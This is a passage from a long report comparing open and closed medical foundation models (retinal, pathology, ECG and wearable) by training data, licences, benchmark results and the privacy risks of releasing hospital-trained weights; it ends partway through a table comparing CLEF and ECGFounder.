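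The published descriptions of MedGemma 2 name the kinds of data used but not their sources. 自由時報 lists health records, medical literature, X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, tissue slides, retinal images, surgical videos and ECGs, all either licensed or with identifying details removed.

### Does MedGemma 2 read ECG signals?

Google probably has not closed the gap for signals, even though ECGs are on that list. A hospital stores an ECG either as a series of voltages or as a picture of the printed trace, and the list does not specify which kind Google used. Toolome, a third-party directory, gives the model's inputs as text, images, 3D volumes, video and, for E4B, audio, but not waveforms. MedGemma 2 therefore probably takes ECGs as pictures, though the directory is not conclusive evidence.

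Reading an ECG as an image can still be useful. ConvAI Innovations fine-tuned the first version of MedGemma on 1.15 million pairs of ECG images and text to make *MedGemma-4B ECGInstruct*, which writes a report from an image of a 12-lead ECG. Training took 72 hours on eight A100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, slightly less than ECG-FM's pretraining run. The developers report a token accuracy of 86.83%, which is how often the model correctly predicted the next piece of text in the reference answers. This metric reflects wording as much as diagnosis, so a fluent report that names the wrong heart rhythm could still score well.

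A picture of an ECG can help a clinic that has only paper records. For a researcher looking for faint patterns that cardiologists cannot see, the original voltages are safer, because drawing and resizing a trace can blur small differences. A model like MedGemma therefore does not replace an encoder for the signal itself.

### Retinal images: RETFound and a cheaper successor

Eye specialists had an open model two years before MedGemma. Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) introduced RETFound in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*. They pretrained it on 1.6 million unlabelled images, of which about 904,000 were colour photographs of the retina and the rest were cross-sectional scans made with light. They hid 75% of each photograph and trained the network to fill in the missing parts, then fine-tuned it to detect eye diseases and predict conditions elsewhere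 in the body, such as heart failure.

RETFound's weights are on Hugging Face behind a short access form, under a licence that forbids commercial use. About 90% of the training photographs came from patients with diabetes at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and researchers have to apply for access to them. The rest came from a public collection. The release was still much more open than what most ECG groups offered in 2023, and it let others test whether such a large private collection was necessary.

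In *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data and 400 times less compute*, Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025) at the University of Edinburgh trained RETFound-Green on 75,000 publicly available images and found that it performed about as well as RETFound or better in their tests. They estimated that RETFound had cost around $10,000 in computing and that their model cost less than $100. Since they were testing their own model, others should repeat the comparison, which the public data and weights make possible.

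General models are also catching up in eye imaging. In *Generalist versus specialist vision foundation models for ocular disease and oculomics* (2025), RETFound's developers compared their model with DINOv2 and DINOv3, two encoders that Meta trained on everyday images. They report that the general encoders adapted well to eye images, but that a newer version of RETFound, trained with Meta's DINOv2 method, still did better.

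### Pathology slides: larger encoders and tighter licences

A pathology slide is a thin slice of stained tissue. A scan of one slide at full magnification can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so developers cut the scan into thousands of small tiles. The encoder processes each tile separately, and a second, smaller network combines its outputs into a diagnosis for the whole slide.

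Three groups released large tile encoders in 2024. Chen, Ding and colleagues, in *Towards a general-purpose foundation model for computational pathology*, trained UNI on 100 million tiles from about 100,000 slides, mostly from two Boston hospitals. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the company Paige trained Virchow on 1.5 million slides. Microsoft and the US hospital network Providence trained Prov-GigaPath on 1.3 billion tiles from 171,189 slides. All three put weights on Hugging Face, but none published its full set of slides.

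Their successors were trained on more slides. UNI 2, released in January 2025, used more than 350,000, and Virchow2 used 3.1 million. H-optimus-1, which the French company Bioptimus released in 2025, used more than a million. The table lists the terms on the developers' download pages in 2025.

| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Terms for the weights | Can outsiders get the slides? |
|---|---|---|---|
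| UNI 2 | Over 350,000 | Non-commercial; no sharing of modified versions; institutional email required | No |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | Non-commercial; no sharing of modified versions | No |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,189 | Research use, not clinical care | No |
| H-optimus-1 | Over 1 million | Non-commercial; no sharing of modified versions | No |
| Midnight-12k | About 12,000 | MIT licence | Yes |

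The ban on sharing modified versions is a serious limit for a foundation model. A hospital that fine-tunes UNI 2 to detect a rare tumour may use the result in its own research but may not give it to another hospital. Pathology has more downloadable encoders than it had in 2024, but some newer ones have stricter licences. Paige released the first Virchow under Apache 2.0, as Bioptimus did with H-optimus-0, but both chose non-commercial licences for the next version.

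Some developers of pathology models don't release their weights. Aignostics, a Berlin company, worked with the Mayo Clinic and the Charité hospital to train an encoder called Atlas on 1.2 million slides. In January 2025 it published Atlas's scores but not its weights. The ECG-FM paper criticized the same practice among developers of ECG models.

Midnight-12k is the exception on training data. Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025) at the company kaiko.ai trained it only on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US government-funded collection that anyone can download. *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* reports that it matched Virchow2 on average after training on less than 1% as many slides. Its results, like those of RETFound-Green, suggest that private collections are less essential than their size implies. It is also the closest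 pathology equivalent to ECG-FM.

### What outsiders found when they compared the encoders

Open weights have allowed outside groups to rank these encoders. Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*. They used 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients with lung, colorectal, stomach or breast cancer. For each of 31 tasks, they froze the encoder and trained a small network on its outputs to predict a feature of the tissue's appearance, a genetic marker or the patient's survival.

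CONCH, an encoder from the same laboratory as UNI, ranked first, just ahead of Virchow2. Both had an average AUROC of about 0.71, compared with 0.69 for Prov-GigaPath. CONCH was trained on 1.17 million pairs of tissue images and captions, a much smaller collection than Virchow2's, so the ranking did not follow the number of slides. Combining the predictions of CONCH and Virchow2 beat the individual models in 55% of the tasks, presumably because the two had learned different things.

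An average of 0.71 is well below the scores that developers usually advertise. Many of the tasks were hard, because a gene mutation may leave little visible trace in the tissue, and survival depends on many things a slide doesn't show. The result is still more useful to a hospital choosing an encoder than 19 separate papers, each with its own patients and methods. The Dresden team needed the models' weights and its own test cases, but not the slides the models were trained on.

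### Why imaging and language opened sooner

The most convincing explanation is that medical imaging could start from models others had already trained and released. RETFound started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. MedGemma started from Gemma, and Meditron, a 2023 medical language model from the Swiss university EPFL, started from Meta's Llama 2.

Borrowing methods alone cannot explain the difference, because ECG researchers did that too. ECG-FM's pretraining came partly from a speech model. What images offer in addition is a common input, since a retina and a street scene are both grids of coloured pixels. MedGemma 1.5 shows how far developers can push this. Its encoder accepts only flat colour images, so Google's program turns a CT scan into a stack of at most 85 of them, each 896 pixels square. It uses the three colour channels for different ranges of tissue density:

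- red covers nearly the whole range, from air in the lungs to dense bone
- green covers soft tissue, such as the organs of the abdomen
- blue covers a narrow band that brings out brain tissue and fresh bleeding

The encoder turns each image into 256 tokens, so a full stack of 85 images takes up 21,760 tokens, which the language model reads together with the question. This lets an encoder that wasn't designed for CT process a three-dimensional scan. The twelve voltage traces of an ECG have no such ready-made encoder unless someone plots them as an image.

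Public datasets only partly explain why medical text and imaging have more open weights than clinical signals. They helped imaging start early, since MIMIC-CXR opened in 2019 and the matching ECG collection from the same hospital only in 2023. Text had a greater advantage, because Meditron's developers could train on published medical articles and guidelines, which contain few of the privacy risks of patient records. But RETFound, UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath all depended mainly on private images, and their developers still released the weights. The Toronto group decided it could not do this with its hospital-trained ECG models. Different attitudes to risk, or differences in what each hospital's lawyers would accept, may therefore explain as much as differences in data.

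Company money made the larger open releases possible. Google paid for MedGemma, and Microsoft helped to build Prov-GigaPath. Google also has a commercial reason to give weights away. Its cloud customers can run MedGemma on Google's servers, and Google suggests using the model to process private records locally before sending anonymised requests to Gemini, its closed model. But the field had already begun to open without company sponsors, through RETFound and UNI, which universities and hospitals led. Some companies, such as Aignostics, kept their weights private.

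Shared file formats explain the least. Radiology has one, DICOM, which nearly every scanner can produce and which makes scans from different hospitals easier to combine. But pathology has produced many downloadable encoders even though its scanners, like ECG machines, have long saved data in their manufacturers' own formats. Free software that reads most slide formats reduced the problem. ECG researchers can convert their files too, as ECG-FM's developers did with seven public collections.

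## ECGFounder and the Toronto hospital models: what is released and what is held back

The ECGFounder team, who work mainly in Beijing, Boston and Atlanta, published the weights of an ECG model trained on the hospital records of more than a million patients. The ECG-FM team published the encoder it had pretrained on public data but withheld the versions it had fine-tuned on Toronto patients' hospital records, citing privacy. Depending on whether such weights can expose patients, either the ECGFounder team took a serious risk or the ECG-FM team could safely have released more.

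### ECGFounder's weights are easier to get than its data

*An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) started with 10,771,552 ECGs from 1,818,247 people in the Harvard-Emory ECG Database. The team removed unreadable and incomplete files and set aside a test group, which left 7,519,035 ECGs from 1,319,128 patients for development. Despite the database's name, these patients probably all came from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, since the database's 2024 count for that hospital alone is also 1,818,247.

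Unlike ECG-FM's encoder, ECGFounder was trained on labels. It still fits the Stanford definition of a foundation model, which doesn't require self-supervision. The team derived labels for 150 possible findings from the written readings that cardiologists and technicians attached to the ECGs. These readings are often incomplete. A cardiologist who reports a dangerous rhythm may not mention a minor abnormality in the same recording. Ordinary training would treat that abnormality as absent and penalise the model for detecting it.

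Li's team reduced that penalty. When a reading omits a finding and the model gives that finding a probability p, the penalty is:

(1.5 − p) × p²

The slope of this curve, 3p(1 − p), determines how strongly training pushes the probability down. It is 0.75 at p = 0.5 but only 0.27 at p = 0.9, where an ordinary squared penalty (p²) would have a slope of 1.8. Training therefore does little to lower a high probability for an unrecorded finding, on the assumption that the cardiologist left it out.

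The team compared ECGFounder with four cardiologists on 523 ECGs, using the consensus of three other cardiologists as the correct answer. The model's average F1 was 0.677 and the cardiologists' was 0.640. But the model's confidence interval ran from 0.480 to 0.802, so the test doesn't show that it reads ECGs better than they do. On a Brazilian test set, ECGFounder reached an AUROC of 0.981. An older network, trained on two million Brazilian ECGs to detect only six findings, reached 0.980.

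Anyone can download ECGFounder's weights from Hugging Face and its code from GitHub. The training data, which Li and colleagues also call publicly available, are public only in a loose sense. Before downloading them, a researcher must obtain credentials from the Brain Data Science Platform, which manages the database, and sign its user agreement. Koscova, Li and colleagues offered the recordings under credentialed access in *The Harvard-Emory ECG Database* (2024) and promised that they would "shortly" be public. In August 2026, ECGBench's catalogue of ECG datasets still listed them as credentialed, under *Harvard-Emory ECG Database (HEEDB)*. Amazon Web Services, which hosts the files, lists a restricted health data licence with a user agreement on its own page, *Harvard-Emory ECG Database*.

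The database has also grown since the team trained the model. ECGBench lists 11,607,261 recordings from 2,167,795 patients, and AWS notes that its managers add new data as it becomes available. An approved researcher rebuilding ECGFounder would need the list of records Li's team used as well as access to the database.

### From 48 recordings to more than ten million

A decade ago, there was too little open ECG data to train a model like ECGFounder. Before 2018, the largest entry in Clifford's list of key open ECG databases held 549 recordings.

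The list of ECG datasets begins in 1980 with the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which contains 48 half-hour recordings. Its makers labelled each of about 109,000 heartbeats and mailed the data on magnetic tape to around 100 sites. Several collections, each with tens of thousands of ECGs, followed around 2020. MIMIC-IV-ECG, the Boston collection used to train ECG-FM, added about 800,000 in 2023, and the Harvard-Emory database added more than ten million.

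Counting recordings exaggerates the growth in ECG data because modern hospital ECGs are so short. The MIT-BIH database holds 24 hours of signal, while ten million ten-second ECGs hold about 27,800 hours. That is roughly 1,200 times as much signal from more than 200,000 times as many recordings. The number of people grew far more than the hours of signal, from at most 48 to about two million, and that matters more for learning how hearts differ. The labels also became cruder. Having experts mark every beat in ten million ECGs would be too expensive, so developers rely on a single reader or on software, and Clifford warns that models will learn the mistakes of both.

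Access to MIMIC-IV-ECG has widened. Gow, Pollard and colleagues (2022), in *MIMIC-IV-ECG*, first released a test version only to members of a research consortium. McKeen and colleagues now list it as a public download. Clifford lists MIMIC-IV as not public, possibly because the accompanying patient records remain restricted. In its 2026 download instructions, PhysioNet uses those records as its example of a dataset that may require credentials, training and a signed agreement. An outsider can therefore pretrain on the Boston ECGs immediately but needs approval to link them to the patients' other tests.

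More recordings from the same hospitals will not make the data representative. Besides the lack of African data, Clifford finds little data from South-East Asia in published models, and says public databases also lack children and people with an ordinary mix of health and disease. Clifford was a senior author of the ECGFounder paper, so the criticism applies to Clifford's own work. In that paper, Li and colleagues list their mostly American data as a limitation.

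Clifford proposes paying researchers in poorer countries to collect ECGs and letting them decide who may use the data. Users in rich countries would pay for access, and the recordings would become public after an embargo of perhaps ten years. The new data would be less open at first, but some of it might otherwise never be collected.

The existing supply of data is not secure either. The US National Institutes of Health has funded PhysioNet for almost 30 years, but Clifford warns that governments are cutting research funding while the cost of preparing large datasets rises. Charging for downloads would go against the repository's purpose. Clifford suggests that PhysioNet could instead test companies' algorithms on hidden data and produce reports for regulators, though companies would probably prefer to use their own data unless regulators gave them a reason not to. All of ECG-FM's pretraining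 data came through PhysioNet. If the repository closed, people could still run the model, but new groups would struggle to retrain it.

### What Toronto withheld and Montreal published

The withheld Toronto models were trained on cardiologists' readings and ultrasound measurements of the heart's pumping. The Montreal Heart Institute team, which had similar hospital records, released close equivalents. Its Hugging Face collection, heartwise's *DeepECG models*, includes models that recognise 77 ECG findings, detect a low ejection fraction at two cut-offs and predict atrial fibrillation within five years. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained them on just over a million of the institute's own ECGs. Their self-supervised model, DeepECG-SSL, uses the same pretraining method as ECG-FM and is almost the same size, with 90.4 million parameters to ECG-FM's 90.9 million.

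Other hospitals can partly make up for the missing Toronto models by fine-tuning the public encoder, ECG-FM, themselves. *CardioLoom* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did this with ultrasound labels from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. ECG-FM detected an ejection fraction below 40% with an AUPRC of 0.670, compared with 0.563 for a similar network trained from random weights. At a second Shanghai hospital, the scores were 0.616 and 0.483. These results show that the encoder helps with the same task on another continent, although the AUPRC scores can't be compared with Toronto's AUROC of 0.929.

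A Toronto detector might also have worked less well at other hospitals. Yu's team built its own model, CardioLoom, and used Zhongshan patients to set its alarm threshold for a low ejection fraction. At that threshold, the model detected 68% of positive ECGs at Zhongshan, 50% at the second Shanghai hospital and 44% in Boston. A hospital using a Toronto model would probably have to adjust it on local patients too. The lack of a downloadable Toronto model most affects small hospitals that have too few ultrasound-linked ECGs to train a detector but enough to adjust one.

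### Ten ECG models compared

Downloadable ECG models are no longer rare. *HuBERT-ECG* describes a model pretrained on 9.1 million ECGs, and Coppola offers its weights in *hubert-ecg-base* under a non-commercial licence. dlaskalab's *ecg-reconstruction-risk* provides a small model trained to fill in hidden stretches of about 7.2 million Brazilian ECGs. Its developers found that the model makes larger errors on the ECGs of people with a higher risk of death, so error size can serve as a risk score. *TolerantECG* describes a model for noisy or incomplete recordings, pretrained on the public Boston collection.

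Two models from 2026 learned from ECGs paired with clinicians' text. Scripps Research in California trained ECG-CLIP on more than 1.7 million ECGs from over 540,000 people. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *New AI ECG Model Detects Acute MI With Fewer Labeled Examples* (2026), it matched the next-best model on three heart diseases with about 91% less labelled data on average. The announcement does not mention releasing weights or data. CardioLoom learned from 2,781,289 pairs of ECGs and reports. Its developers name a project repository but do not mention weights. They keep the hospital data private because of patient privacy and institutional restrictions.

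The table gives the terms in the developers' papers, download pages and announcements from 2024 to 2026.

| Model | Training data | Can outsiders get the data? | Weights | Code | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM, public encoder | About 700,000 ECGs from seven public collections | Yes | Yes | Data preparation, training and testing | MIT |
| ECG-FM, Toronto versions | The public encoder, fine-tuned on Toronto records | Not the Toronto records | No | As above | None |
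| ECGFounder | 7.5 million Harvard-Emory ECGs | With credentials | Yes | GitHub repository | Not stated in the paper |
| DeepECG-SL | 1.0 million Montreal ECGs | No | Yes | Data preparation and testing | Not stated in the paper |
| DeepECG-SSL | 1.9 million ECGs, just over half from Montreal | Only the Boston and Brazilian parts | Yes | Data preparation and testing | Not stated in the paper |
| HuBERT-ECG | 9.1 million ECGs | Unclear | Yes | GitHub repository | Non-commercial (CC BY-NC 4.0) |
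| ecg-reconstruction-risk | 7.2 million Brazilian ECGs | Unclear | Yes | Code to run the model | Research use only |
| TolerantECG | MIMIC-IV-ECG | Yes, the recordings | Yes | Code to run the model | Unclear |
| ECG-CLIP | 1.7 million ECGs with clinicians' notes | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| CardioLoom | 2.8 million ECGs with reports | No | Not mentioned | Repository named | Not stated in the paper |

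Seven of the ten models have downloadable weights, but outsiders can clearly obtain the full set of training ECGs for only three: the public ECG-FM encoder, TolerantECG and, with credentials, ECGFounder. The sample favors models with download pages, which are easier to find. Even so, the 2024 complaint about unshared weights is less accurate in late 2026. Training data are now less available than weights, as in medical imaging.

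Because two Canadian models have open weights, Yu's team at a Shanghai hospital could start CardioLoom's ECG encoder from DeepECG-SSL and download ECG-FM for comparison, without asking either Canadian team for patient records. Other groups will be able to build on CardioLoom in the same way only if its developers publish its weights.

### How a released model could expose a patient

Training can leave traces of individual patient records in a model's weights. A model has memorised a record when it has stored details of that record as well as patterns that many patients share. Membership inference tries to use these traces to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

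To try this on a Toronto model, someone would need the person's ECG. They would run it through the model and compare the output with outputs for ECGs known not to be in the training data. Models are often more confident about examples they have trained on, so unusual confidence would suggest that the person was a Toronto patient. The 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning* reports that most studies link memorisation closely to this kind of attack, though nobody has measured the exact relationship. It also finds that the risk varies widely across training examples.

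A successful attack on a Toronto model would reveal that someone had visited the emergency department or stayed at one of two general hospitals between 2010 and 2018. An attack on the ejection fraction model would also reveal that they had a heart ultrasound at about the same time. This information is private, but someone who already has the patient's ECG may well know it. The harm would be greater if the training data covered a single stigmatised disease, because being in the data would then reveal the diagnosis.

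Removing names does not make an ECG fully anonymous, since its shape depends partly on the individual heart. The pretraining method that Toronto and Montreal share relies on this, because the network has to learn some features that distinguish individuals in order to match neighbouring segments from one person. Someone with a named person's ECG could in principle use such features to search for that person in an anonymous database. The success of pretraining does not show how often that search would work, especially years later or among millions of people. The danger comes mainly from releasing recordings, since a classifier's weights do not give an attacker a database to search.

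### What researchers have measured

The Montreal team's privacy test is the closest available guide to the Toronto models, because the networks and the type of data are so similar. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues gave a simple classifier the 77 scores their model produced for each ECG, and tested whether it could tell which ECGs were in the training data.

On the Montreal institute's own data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.6, not far above guessing. It rose above 0.95 when the outside ECGs came from MIMIC-IV or UK Biobank, a British research collection. The team attributes these high scores to characteristics of the datasets. A classifier can reach such a score by detecting differences between datasets, such as a different mix of diseases, without recognising any patient. The result on the Montreal data is therefore more informative about individual privacy, and it suggests a small average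 risk.

Nolin-Lapalme's team tested an attack that used only the model's final scores, but anyone who downloads the weights could attempt a stronger one by also examining the calculations inside the network. The average can also be low even if the model has memorised a few patients with unusual ECGs. McKeen and colleagues report no comparable measurement for the withheld Toronto models, though they could make one and publish the result without releasing any weights.

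Researchers have studied memorisation more thoroughly in a model of written health records. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, which predicts the next entries in a patient's sequence of diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. They compared 10,000 samples from the training and test groups and found no statistically significant difference in the score meant to reveal whether a record was in the training data, even when they gave the model a long stretch of each record.

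The researchers also checked whether the model would reveal sensitive diagnoses after removing every direct mention of them from the input. The model flagged nobody when given only a patient's age. With the first 50 entries of a record, it flagged 202 patients as having a mental health condition, and 72% of them did have one, but it found only 11% of all the patients with such a condition.

However, a correct prediction does not prove memorisation. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In a more worrying case, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little except falls. To test whether the model had memorised patients, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the ages of those whose conditions it had predicted correctly. If a small change made a prediction disappear, the model had probably memorised the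 person. In the two examples they describe in detail, the model gave similar predictions for similar ages, which suggests it was using general patterns. They were more concerned about patients with rare diagnoses, and found two rare codes that led the model to reveal a related sensitive condition.

An ECG classifier poses less of this second kind of risk because it only scores a fixed list of findings and cannot write out a patient's history. But the concern about rare patients still applies, and developers most want to use pretrained models for rare diseases. A model fine-tuned on a hundred people with an inherited rhythm disorder needs a more careful privacy test than one trained on half a million routine ECGs.

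Measurements so far have not established whether the Toronto models would be safe to release. The ECGFounder team accepted a similar uncertainty. Access to its database requires credentials and a signed agreement, but anyone can download the weights trained on the same records without signing one. This arrangement makes sense only if the weights reveal far less than the recordings. The available evidence supports that assumption for typical patients, but there is little evidence about unusual ones.

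### Ways to share a hospital model safely

Pretraining only on public data, as Toronto did for its released encoder, is the safest option. Anyone can already download those recordings, so learning that a record was in the training data reveals almost nothing new. But the encoder cannot learn from the hospital's own 622,000 ECGs, and it inherits the gaps in public collections.

The Toronto hospital could also give its fine-tuned weights to approved researchers. It could start with the conditions in PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0*, whose signatories promise not to try to identify any person or institution in the data, not to share their access, and to report anything that might identify a patient. The hospital could not recall a copied file, and the agreement would deter only people who feared being caught, but these safeguards may be enough for a model with a small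 measured risk.

Testing models inside hospitals avoids moving patient records. Nolin-Lapalme's team evaluated its models on 507,538 private ECGs from seven outside health systems, and packages them as ready-to-use software that other hospitals can run locally. If Toronto wanted to keep its weights, it could instead run other groups' models on its own test patients and publish the scores, much as the PhysioNet Challenges do with hidden data. This would show whether other models match Toronto's 0.929 on the same patients, but not how the Toronto model performs elsewhere.

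A developer can also reduce the risk during training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single patient's record can change the finished model much. An early version of the Montreal paper, *Foundation models for generalizable electrocardiogram interpretation*, estimates that this lowers AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05. The journal version omits that figure and states that the team did not evaluate the trade-off, so the estimate is uncertain. If it is right, the loss would be several times larger than DeepECG-SSL's 0.009 advantage over its supervised counterpart in detecting a low ejection fraction.

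### Commercial reasons for holding back

The owner of a trained model may withhold the weights in order to sell the model or license it exclusively. This can be a reasonable choice, because income from a product can pay for clinical trials, regulatory approval and technical support, which a company may be reluctant to fund if competitors can use the same weights for free. The public loses more when public money paid for the research or the patients had no say in how others used their records.

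The Toronto case shows little sign of a commercial motive. WangLab UofT released ECG-FM's public weights under the MIT licence, which lets any company build a product on them. A team mainly trying to protect a future product would have had reason to restrict the encoder too. The laboratory released the weights it had trained on public records and withheld those it had trained on private ones, as it would if it were concerned about privacy. The hospital network could still have a commercial interest in the fine-tuned models, but its published decisions can be explained without one.

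Other cases are harder to interpret. HuBERT-ECG's non-commercial licence may protect a business interest or reflect conditions on the training data. The ban on clinical use of ecg-reconstruction-risk is a safety warning, since its developers state that the model is not a medical device. One of CardioLoom's authors works for Medtronic, which makes heart devices, but the company did not sponsor the study, and the authors cite privacy as one reason for keeping the data closed. A private foundation and a US government research centre funded ECG-CLIP. The government funding strengthens the case for releasing the model, but it doesn't explain why the announcement leaves out any mention of weights.

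Privacy and commercial concerns call for different release terms. A hospital worried about patient privacy can share a model with approved researchers, including those at companies, while one protecting a product can make the model free for research and charge businesses to use it. A developer that refuses both options should explain what other risk it is trying to avoid.

Openness can also benefit the owner. The American Heart Association developed an ECG database at about the same time as the MIT-BIH team but never made it public. Clifford calls this database tremendously influential but thinks it never matched the fame and impact of the MIT-BIH database, which became a standard for testing heart-rhythm software before US regulatory approval.

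## Wearable, sleep and brain-wave models: Apple, Google and the open alternatives

Outsiders can download most of the hospital ECG models compared so far. Smartwatch models are harder to obtain because the largest collections of recordings belong to Apple and Google, which also sell the watches. In sleep and brain-wave research, hospitals and universities hold much more of the data. Comparing these fields helps show whether the lack of open weights is related to the signals themselves or to who owns the recordings.

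### What Apple and Google have trained

Apple trained its models on data from the Apple Heart and Movement Study, which it sponsors and conducts with the American Heart Association and Brigham and Women's Hospital. More than 278,000 US adults agreed to share data from their iPhones and Apple Watches. The study ran from November 2019 to February 2025, according to *Wrist Photoplethysmography Predicts Dietary Information* (2025), which used the study's pulse recordings to look for signs of recent meals.

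*Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023) describes the first models, which handled raw pulse and ECG signals. A watch records the pulse automatically several times a day, but it takes an ECG only when the wearer touches it with a finger. *Wearable Accelerometer Foundation Models for Health via Knowledge Distillation* (2024) used simultaneous pulse and movement recordings to transfer a pulse model's knowledge to a model for the movement sensor.

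Apple's Wearable Health Behavior Model (WBM), introduced in *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), learns from daily behaviour instead of raw signals. It uses 27 measures, such as step count, resting heart rate and walking speed. A week of data becomes a table with 168 rows, one for each hour, and 54 columns, 27 for the measures and 27 to mark missing values. During pretraining, the network learns to give similar outputs for weeks from the same person. Erturk's team tested it on 57 health questions, including whether someone had ever smoked, was pregnant or had slept well. They report that it beat a strong baseline, did best on behaviour-driven tasks such as predicting sleep, and improved an existing pulse model's results on most tasks when combined with it.

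Google's Large Sensor Model (LSM) uses minute-by-minute readings from Fitbit and Pixel watches. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the model filled gaps in recordings better as its developers increased the data, computing and model size, and that it could learn to recognise types of exercise from few labelled examples. *SensorLM* (2025) paired similar recordings with written descriptions. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) describes a model in the style of LSM-2, the second version, pretrained on 40 million hours of Fitbit data, which is far less than Google's newest dataset contains.

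| Model | People | Pretraining data | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple pulse model (2023) | About 141,000 | About 20 million segments | Optical pulse |
| Apple ECG model (2023) | About 106,000 | About 3.75 million recordings of 30 seconds | Single-lead ECG |
| Apple WBM (2025) | 161,855 | About 2.5 billion hours | 27 hourly measures |
| Google LSM (2024) | Over 165,000 | Up to 40 million hours | Heart rate, movement, skin and altitude readings |
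| Google's 2026 model | 5 million | Over 2 billion hours | Minute-level data from five sensors |

Neither Apple nor Google had released weights or training code for WBM, LSM or LSM-2 by July 2026, according to *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Both companies also keep the recordings used to build these models private, so outsiders have only the papers to work from.

### What an outsider can check in a closed paper

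Apple's figures for the size of its dataset are consistent, since 15.14 million weeks of 168 hours make about 2.54 billion hours. Google's are harder to reconcile. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) describes its pretraining set as both over 2 billion hours and over one trillion minutes. Two billion hours are only 120 billion minutes, or 600 billion if each of the five sensors is counted separately. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as another way of counting, but outsiders cannot access the dataset to check.

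Nobody outside the companies can reproduce the published scores or test the same weights on new patients. This matters because Erturk and colleagues drew their training and test groups from the same Apple study. They acknowledge that the study underrepresents women, older adults and ethnic minorities, and that its participants may differ from other people in income and interest in health. A hospital with many older patients cannot measure how much worse the model would do for them.

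The WBM and LSM-2 papers describe their methods in enough detail for others to attempt to rebuild the models. Schuetz and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University and Imperial College London, wrote their own versions of both models and trained them on data they could share. Two members of the team are also affiliated with Google.

Their data came from My Heart Counts, a Stanford study app that has collected iPhone and Apple Watch readings since 2015. The shared dataset, OpenMHC, covers 11,894 people and more than 67 million hours. That is more hours than Google used for LSM, but only 2–3% as many as Apple used for WBM. Half the participants contributed less than about a week of data. Qualified researchers can download the dataset after accepting an online agreement.

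The team tested the rebuilt models on 32 characteristics, including age, blood pressure and self-reported illnesses. The scores below show how much each method reduced error compared with a simple linear model. A negative score means the method did worse than the linear model.

| Method | All 32 tasks | Vital signs and blood tests | Medical conditions and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt LSM-2 | +16.5% | +27.0% | −1.3% |
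| XGBoost, using 495 hand-designed features | +12.3% | +16.8% | −1.8% |
| MultiRocket, using automatically extracted features | +8.1% | +9.2% | −4.8% |
| Rebuilt WBM | +5.3% | +8.8% | −2.6% |

The rebuilt LSM-2 was the best overall, but XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, was close behind. No method beat the linear model on medical conditions, though it had an advantage there because only it also received each person's age, sex and body mass index. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a large wearable model adds much to what a doctor already knows about a patient.

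WBM's low score is weak evidence of how well Apple's original performs. In 62.7% of cases, the person had no week with enough data for WBM, so the team used the linear model's prediction instead. LSM-2 still did substantially better than WBM on the remaining cases. Much of its lead seems to come from using data at finer time intervals. When the team gave LSM-2 hourly data and trained it on the same people as WBM, its overall score fell to +4.5%.

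Erturk and colleagues found in early experiments that training a network to fill in hidden data worked poorly for behavioural measures, so they trained WBM to match weeks from the same person instead. But LSM-2, which learns by filling in hidden data, did best in the Stanford tests. Both findings may be right, since the two groups used different data and time steps. Only Apple can run WBM's original weights on OpenMHC, which would show how much of the model's performance holds up outside Apple's study.

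Computing power was not the obstacle, since pretraining took about three GPU-hours for the rebuilt WBM and 45 for LSM-2, far less than ECG-FM needed. Schuetz's team has released both sets of weights, and OpenMHC offers a version of LSM-2 that uses a week of data. That version's OpenRAIL licence allows reuse with some restrictions. Other researchers now have a usable model, though Schuetz and colleagues warn that it may not perform like Google's.

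### Nokia's open models for pulse and ECG

Nokia Bell Labs has published open models for two of the signals Apple studied first: PaPaGei for the optical pulse and CLEF for single-lead ECG. The published scores don't allow a fair comparison between PaPaGei and Apple's pulse model, because Apple's scores come from private recordings.

In *CLEF*, Shu, Charlton and colleagues (2025) pretrained their model on the first ten-second ECG from each of 161,352 patients in the public Boston collection that ECG-FM also used. That is almost exactly as many people as Apple used for WBM, but the recordings total only about 450 hours. Hours are a poor way to compare wearable data with hospital data, since one ECG may contain more diagnostic detail than a day of step counts.

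CLEF learns by matching two noisy copies of one ECG and keeping other patients' ECGs apart. It pushes a low-risk and a high-risk patient further apart than two patients with similar risks, whereas ordinary training of this kind treats all other patients as equally different. The risks come from SCORE2, a formula that doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease. The Boston data contain only three of the formula's seven inputs (age, sex and blood pressure), so CLEF gives less weight to risk scores based on little information. On average, CLEF's AUROC was 1.8% higher than that of the same network with ordinary matching.

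During pretraining, the program picks one of the 12 leads at random for each ECG, so that users can later adapt the network to whichever lead their device records. Shu's team compared CLEF with ECGFounder, the model trained on labelled Harvard-Emory records. They fine-tuned both on the same data and tested them on the same recordings. The table gives AUROCs for the medium-sized CLEF.

| Test | Lead | CLEF | ECGFounder |
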